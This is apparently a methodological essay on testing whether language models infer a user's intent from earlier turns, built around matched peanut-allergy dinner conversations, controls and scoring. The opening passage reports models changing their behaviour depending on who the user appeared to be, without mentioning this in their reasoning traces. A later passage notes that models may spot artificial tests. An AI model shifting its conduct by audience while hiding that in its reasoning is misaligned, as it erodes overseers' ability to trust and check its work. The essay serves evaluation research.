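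Kwon's failing models represent an intent without fully acting on it, whereas commercial models sometimes act on an inference about the user that they don't mention. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave 24 models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 models reported less confidence that they would act as they had said they would. The decrease was statistically significant in 16.

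References to recognising the user appeared in fewer than 3% of the reasoning traces from the latest Claude and GPT models, but in 63% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A researcher relying on the traces would usually have missed the effect in the Claude and GPT models. Zhong and colleagues detected it by keeping the task fixed, changing the information about the user, and comparing the answers, without reading any activations.

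## Designing a test that a plausible guess cannot pass

Zhong and colleagues change one thing and compare the answers, and the same approach can test whether a model infers intent from a conversation. The experimenter writes matched histories, conversations that differ earlier but end in the same message, so that only the history can reveal what the user wants. A plausible guess based only on the final message stays the same when the history changes, so it will be wrong for some versions.

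People accept generic accounts too easily, even of themselves, so showing them the model's account of a user's intent and asking whether it is right would be an easier test to run but an unreliable one.

### Why generic descriptions seem accurate

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about hobbies, personal characteristics and secret ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all the same, and Forer had taken the text largely from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5.

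On average, the students marked 10.2 of the sketch's 13 statements as true, and 38 of them agreed that they tended to be self-critical. They were probably right about that, but they mistakenly treated the match as evidence that the questionnaire worked. Forer argued that a person's agreement confirms nothing when the description would fit anyone, and that predictions must differ between people before confirming them means much.

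Chatbots can produce the same effect. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined posts on Chinese social media about fortune-telling with language models. Many of the users who took a position called DeepSeek's predictions highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this to users matching general statements to their own lives, and to people being more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure.

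Forer's argument suggests a better way to use people's judgements. Each user could read two accounts, one the model wrote from their own conversation and one it wrote from another user's conversation on the same topic, and pick the one that better describes their intent. If users pick their own account only half the time, the accounts contain nothing specific to them, however accurate they seem.

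### Shortcuts in tests of social reasoning

An answer key removes the problem of persuasive wording, but a model can still reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 language models on six kinds of social-reasoning task. One kind was based on a test psychologists give to children. In the test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she'll look in the basket.

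GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the standard stories of this kind correctly. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, so that the returning character could see where the object was. It seems to have recognised a familiar story and given the usual ending. The stories were few and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a nearly perfect score can depend on a detail the test never varied.

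Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing a difficult question with an easy one and giving credit only when the model gets both right. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) applies a similar rule to pairs of conversations in which a user makes a booking. Both conversations in a pair mention the same two values for some detail, and only a final cue shows which one applies. The share of pairs in which a model chose correctly both times ranged from 2.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

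Choosing at random would get 25% of the pairs right, but the Qwen model got only 2.7%. The most likely explanation is that it nearly always chose the same value in both twins, which would make it right in one and wrong in the other. Scoring each twin separately would hide this pattern, because the model's accuracy would be about 50%.

### What happens when researchers alter a conversation

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) altered conversation histories in ten ways to see what models use, such as reordering turns, removing them and shuffling the words within them. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the real next reply. On everyday dialogues, shuffling the words in every earlier turn raised the perplexity of a small transformer (the type of network behind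 today's language models) by only 0.15, from 28.73. The order of the words in the history therefore had almost no influence on the model's predictions, although the words themselves had some.

Such a small reaction may mean that the model ignores the history, or that the next reply hardly depends on it, as in small talk. Sankar and colleagues also used a task in which two people have to work out which friend they have in common. On that task, cutting the history to its last turn nearly tripled the transformer's perplexity, from 10.6 to about 30.7, so even these models used earlier turns when the task required it.

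Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote conversations for *CHARP* in which the model needs earlier messages to answer the last one. In one, a user mentions that their sister is a baker in France and later asks which different country might suit her. The model also receives a passage about bakeries in both France and Germany. In the easy version, the last message says "other than France". In the hard version it doesn't, so the model has to use the earlier message to rule out France.

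| Model | Correct, easy version | Correct, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base, trained on the FaithDial dialogues | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL-base, trained on the FaithDial dialogues | 21% | 13% |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 66% | 56% |
| Mixtral, shown three examples | 71% | 64% |

Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that models learned to ignore the history from the FaithDial dialogues, because they could write a suitable reply to most of them by paraphrasing the passage. The low scores on the easy version suggest that the trained models often ignored the last message too. ChatGPT and Mixtral, which had no such training, scored only 7 to 10 points lower when they needed the history.

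Newer models react to earlier turns. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier turns. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, a model judge found a difference between the two answers that could change what the user does, such as a different recommendation.

Some of those differences may be random, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition. When the model received a summary of the earlier turns instead of the full text, its answers satisfied the request almost as well (3.78 against 3.80 out of 4), yet 30.8% still differed materially from the originals, which makes random variation more plausible. Having the model answer each full conversation twice would show how many such differences arise when the input is the same.

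The answers written without any history scored 3.31 out of 4, so ignoring the conversation lowered average quality only a little. One reason is that many messages are self-contained. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, estimate that this is true of 36.4% of later user messages in real conversations. Average quality on a random sample of chats is therefore a weak test of whether a model uses earlier turns correctly.

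A change in the reply isn't enough either, because the history can also affect a reply in ways it shouldn't. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for code that plots data with one method and later asks for a different method. The model carries over a setting from its earlier code, which introduces a bug. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, and attributed this to carry-over from earlier turns. A good test has to specify in advance how each history should change the answer.

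### A question about peanuts

Suppose a user sends three messages. The first is "My sister is allergic to peanuts and my brother loves them", or the same sentence with the siblings swapped. The second says which sibling is coming to dinner. The third is always "Does satay sauce contain peanuts?"

| First message | Second message | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sister allergic, brother loves peanuts | My sister is coming to dinner | To avoid peanuts |
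| Sister allergic, brother loves peanuts | My brother is coming to dinner | To include peanuts |
| Brother allergic, sister loves peanuts | My sister is coming to dinner | To include peanuts |
| Brother allergic, sister loves peanuts | My brother is coming to dinner | To avoid peanuts |

The factual answer is the same in all four versions, since satay sauce usually contains peanuts. Only the reason for asking differs.

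People who ask whether a food contains peanuts are often worried about an allergy, so "avoid" is the plausible guess, but it is right in only two of the four versions. A model that uses only the first message or only the second also gets 50%, because it needs the first to know which sibling has the allergy and the second to know which one is the guest.

A program that just counts words also fails the test, because swapping the siblings in the first message changes only the order of its words. The program can tell who is coming to dinner, but not which version of the first message it received.

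A model can still score above 50% without combining the messages properly. For example, the rule "avoid peanuts unless the brother loves them and is coming" gives the right answer in three of the four versions. The experimenter should therefore report both overall accuracy and how often the model gets all four versions of a scenario right. Flipping a coin for each version would get all four right in one scenario out of 16 on average, and giving the same answer every time would never do so.

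### What each control rules out

A control changes or removes part of the conversation to check for other explanations for a good score. The middle column shows the expected accuracy, against the original answer key, of a model that combines the two messages.

| Control | Expected accuracy | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The last message alone | 50% | The question itself reveals the intent |
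| History from an unrelated conversation | 50% | Any history would improve the score |
| Words of the first message shuffled | About 50% | The vocabulary is enough |
| First and second messages exchanged | Unchanged | The model relies on which message came last |
| A classifier that counts words | 50% | The versions differ in telltale words |
| Human readers | Near 100% | The conversation doesn't settle the intent |

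The last message is identical in all four versions, so a model that sees only that message can't be expected to score above 50%. Running this control is still useful because it shows the model's default guess. If the model answers "avoid" 95% of the time without a history, then the two "include" versions provide most of the evidence, for the same reason that uncommon motives did in the base-rate example.

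When the borrowed history is about a birdhouse, the model should return to its default guess. If it answers "include" more often after any cheerful conversation, the tone is affecting it. The test's main comparison uses a history from one of the other peanut versions, and the model's answer should change to fit that version.

Before running a shuffling test, an experimenter has to decide what effect each shuffle should have. Exchanging the first two messages leaves the user's intent unchanged, so a model that loses accuracy is sensitive to message order when it doesn't matter. Shuffling the words of the first message removes the information about who has the allergy, so a model that stays accurate must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

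The word-count control has a precedent in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020). Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activations of dialogue models to predict properties such as a speaker's intent. Averaging the vectors for the individual words usually worked at least as well as using the representations the models had built from the whole conversation. Kwon made the same check on the birdhouse messages.

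A test that passes this control can still have shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets with trivial patterns that no program could detect from only part of the input. The peanut example has such a pattern because its first message always mentions the allergic sibling first. A program could answer "avoid" whenever the guest is the first sibling mentioned, and get every version right without using the meaning of "allergic". Beginning half of the first messages with the sibling who loves peanuts would remove this shortcut.

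Testing human readers shows whether the conversation contains enough information to infer the user's intent. Arai and Ren (2026) tested people in *DRInQ*, using a related task that keeps a question fixed and varies the described scene. For instance, if a timid guest asks a host beside a draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. The wrong options are interpretations that would fit other scenes. On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while 12 models scored between 45% and 67%.

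The real gap between human and model scores is probably smaller. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which raises the human score. They also selected the difficult items partly because a model and the annotators tended to disagree on them, which lowers the models' scores. To avoid both problems, one group of readers should check the items and another should take the test, and no model's answers should affect the selection.

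With open models, the experimenter can add a more direct control by blocking the model's attention to particular words. Dokme and Heck did this in eight models for the words in which a user had stated a value. The models' accuracy on that value fell from between 47% and 61% to between 20% and 24%, while blocking other passages of the same length barely changed it. If blocking the word "allergic" has no effect on a model's answers about peanuts, those answers must come from something other than that word.

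### How well a guesser can do by luck

Suppose the test has 200 separate scenarios, each used in one randomly chosen version. A guesser's score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would score within two standard errors of 50%, so any score up to about 57% is compatible with chance.

Those scenarios have to be independent. If the experimenter writes 20 templates and makes ten scenarios from each by changing the food and the relatives, a model will tend to get scenarios from the same template right or wrong together. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the model's overall score grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 scenarios then provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and chance could explain scores up to about 62%.

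Running all four versions of every scenario takes 800 conversations, but these cover only 200 independent scenarios. Repeating each conversation ten times shows how consistent the model is on those scenarios but doesn't add new ones.

### Making the inference harder

A strong model will probably find the basic version easy, since the answer follows almost logically from two short sentences. Harder versions can show where the model starts to fail.

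The first change is to separate the message about the allergy from the message about dinner with exchanges on other subjects, perhaps 5, 20 or 100 of them. Because longer conversations are also harder in general, a comparison version should put the same exchanges before the message about the allergy, so that the length stays constant and only the distance changes.

Distracting details that shouldn't change the answer also make the task harder. The user could mention a cousin who hates coriander, a neighbour with a nut allergy who isn't invited, or an earlier dinner with the other sibling. Every version of a scenario needs the same distractions, or the distractions could reveal which version it is.

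The user can also correct the guest list. "My brother can't make it, so my sister is coming instead" changes the intent, while "I thought about asking my brother instead, but I won't" leaves it unchanged. Intent-Eval used the same contrast between accepted and rejected changes. If the test includes both kinds of message, a model can't pass by always choosing the sibling mentioned last.

Corrections may be harder to handle when several turns separate them from the question. Dokme and Heck measured how much eight models relied on the original mention of an old value and on that of its replacement. Right after the change, all eight relied more on the new one. Four turns later, four models relied more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference. The peanut question should therefore sometimes come straight after the correction and sometimes much later.

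The hardest cases involve motives that the user implies but never states. For example, a user might mention that her sister "still talks about the ambulance" after a bowl of peanut noodles, without saying that her sister has an allergy. The birdhouse messages are harder still, because a person's wish for praise doesn't follow logically from anything they say. Less certain motives also make the answer key less certain. If eight out of ten readers think that a user wants praise, an estimate of about 80% is a better target than "yes".

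### When the history leaves the motive open

A reliable model should also recognise when the conversation doesn't settle the question. In some scenarios, the second message could be "One of them is coming to dinner." The experimenter flips a coin to decide which sibling is coming and never reveals the result, so the right answer is "cannot tell".

A model could get all of these right by always answering "cannot tell", so it needs separate scores for open and settled conversations. Asking for a probability gives more information. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a probability was from what actually happened:

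B = (p − o)²

The score is (p − o)², where p is the model's stated probability that the user wants to avoid peanuts, and o is 1 if the user does and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A probability of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the user wants to avoid peanuts and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when the user wants to include them. A probability of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

This rule rewards honest estimates. If the true chance is q, the average score for an estimate p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

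The table applies the rule to 160 settled conversations and 40 open ones, with "avoid" correct in half of each.

| How the model answers | Settled | Open | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives "avoid" 90% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Always gives "avoid" 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives the right motive 90% if settled, and "avoid" 90% if open | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Gives the right motive 90% if settled, and "avoid" 50% if open | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

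The model that guesses confidently scores lower than one that always answers "I don't know". The last two models have similar overall scores and identical accuracy on settled conversations, but their scores on open conversations differ clearly because only the last model detects when it lacks information.

An estimate of exactly 50% is best here only because the experimenter flipped a coin. A sensible reader might say 65%, reasoning that real people with an allergic guest are more likely to ask about peanuts. The experimenter can allow for this by having human readers make estimates for the same conversations and deciding before the test what range counts as "cannot tell".

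### Running the test

The order of the steps matters because some of them can contaminate others.

1. Before running any model, write down the intent behind each conversation, the expected result of each control and the scoring rules. Tannenbaum froze the design and analysis in this way before generating any answers.
2. Write the assistant's earlier turns by hand and keep them the same in every version, for example "Thanks, noted."
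3. Let the model reply to the last message as it would to any user, and save the reply.
4. Put the probing question to a separate copy of the conversation that doesn't contain the saved reply.
5. Ask the question in several wordings, each in its own copy.
6. Repeat every reply and every question, perhaps ten times, at the settings that ordinary users get.
7. Have someone who doesn't know which version produced each answer score it.

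The assistant's turns need this care because a model that writes its own turns might say "I'll keep your sister's allergy in mind" after the first message, and later rely on that remark instead of on what the user wrote. Some experiments may want to include this effect, since real conversations contain it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) measures it by replaying the user's messages from nearly 3,000 conversations, replacing all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and comparing the final results with the originals.

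The ordinary reply has to come first because the probing question can suggest an answer, just as asking about suspicion can create suspicion. The saved reply stays out of the copy because the model could otherwise read the intent from its own words, such as "Yes, so choose another sauce for your sister".

The wording of a prompt can noticeably change a model's score. On one set of social questions, Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 79% right when it picked an answer directly and 72% when it first reasoned step by step. For the peanut conversation, the experimenter might ask an open question about why the user wants to know in one copy, and offer the choices "avoid", "include" and "cannot tell" in another. Further copies can ask who has the allergy and who is coming to dinner. If the model answers both of these questions correctly but gets the motive wrong, its problem lies in combining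 the two facts.

The scorer can judge each reply without seeing the conversation history, deciding only whether the reply treats peanuts as something to avoid, something to include, or neither. A program then compares that decision with the answer key. Hiding the history matters because a scorer who knew that the peanut-loving brother was coming might read enthusiasm into a plain "Yes, it does."

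Judging the overall quality of a reply does require the conversation history. Ghaddar and colleagues found that FaithDial's automatic scorer, which compares a reply only with the supplied passage, flagged 16% of their correct answers as unsupported, but only 0.6% of the replies from a model that usually failed to answer the user.

Many replies will probably fall into the "neither" group. "Yes, satay sauce is usually made with peanuts" fits every version. So does "Yes, so it's fine for your brother but not for your sister", which uses the first message and ignores the second. If most replies are like this, the experimenter can run a second set that ends with "Should I serve satay sauce or sweet chilli sauce?" The best answer to that question depends on the guest, and the model has to pick one sauce.

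### Reading statements and replies together

A right statement and a right reply in a single conversation prove little, because a model that always assumes an allergy will get both right in half the conversations and both wrong in the other half. In the table, a statement or reply therefore counts as right only if it is right in all four versions of a scenario.

| | Right reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
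| **Right statement** | The model combined the messages, and its reply fits the result. | The model can work out the intent when asked. It may not have done so before replying, or it may have given priority to something else, such as caution about allergies. |
| **Wrong statement** | The history shaped the reply, but the question failed to bring this out. The wording of the question may be at fault. | There is no evidence of a correct inference. The questions about the allergy and the guest can show whether the model lost a fact or failed to combine the two. |

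A model that answers questions about users well but treats all users alike would probably produce the top-right combination. Restating the user's intent in the conversation, as Tack and colleagues did, would show whether such a model can act on that intent.

A study that only asked models questions could easily miss the bottom-left combination. That combination also shows why a wrong explanation doesn't prove that a reply was a guess.

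Random variation will put some scenarios in the wrong cell. A model that answers each of the four versions correctly 90% of the time will get all four right in only about 66% of single attempts (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Taking the most common answer over ten runs reduces this problem, and reporting the individual runs as well shows how often a real user would get the wrong reply.

### Limits of the test

A model that passes can infer a purpose by combining two remarks, with the distances between them and the distractions that the experimenter tried. Passing doesn't show that it can infer why a particular person wants comfort or is asking about a medicine. The cues to those motives are weaker, and the experimenter's answer key for them is often only a considered opinion.

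As with Cheng and colleagues' probing questions, a model may state the user's intent correctly and reply correctly without using the same inference for both. Steering or blocking parts of an open model can provide some evidence of whether the inference is shared, but comparing answers can't.

The conversations are artificial, and a capable model may notice. It might then treat the messages as a logic puzzle and connect them more carefully than it would in ordinary use. The dinner is also fictional, so the motive in the answer key is too. A model that answers "This looks like a test of whether I remember who has the allergy" has identified the true motive but would be scored as wrong. The experimenter should count such answers separately.

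A published test will also lose value as developers train on it or on similar examples. Shapira and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the oldest datasets, and suggested that earlier exposure to them may be one reason. It would help detect this if testers kept some scenarios private and used relationships and topics in them that don't appear in the public ones.

Real conversations could address some of these limits. Many users send the same short messages, such as "make it shorter" or "why?", after very different histories. An experimenter could take pairs of conversations that end in the same words from a collection like Jin and colleagues', in which users recorded their reasons. The model would infer each user's reason twice, once from that user's own history and once from the other's. If the first inference matches the user's note no better than the second, the model is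 guessing what people usually mean by the message. If the first matches much better, that would be evidence that the model uses the history to infer motives that no experimenter invented. The two conversations should share a topic, because otherwise an inference could match the note just by mentioning the right subject.
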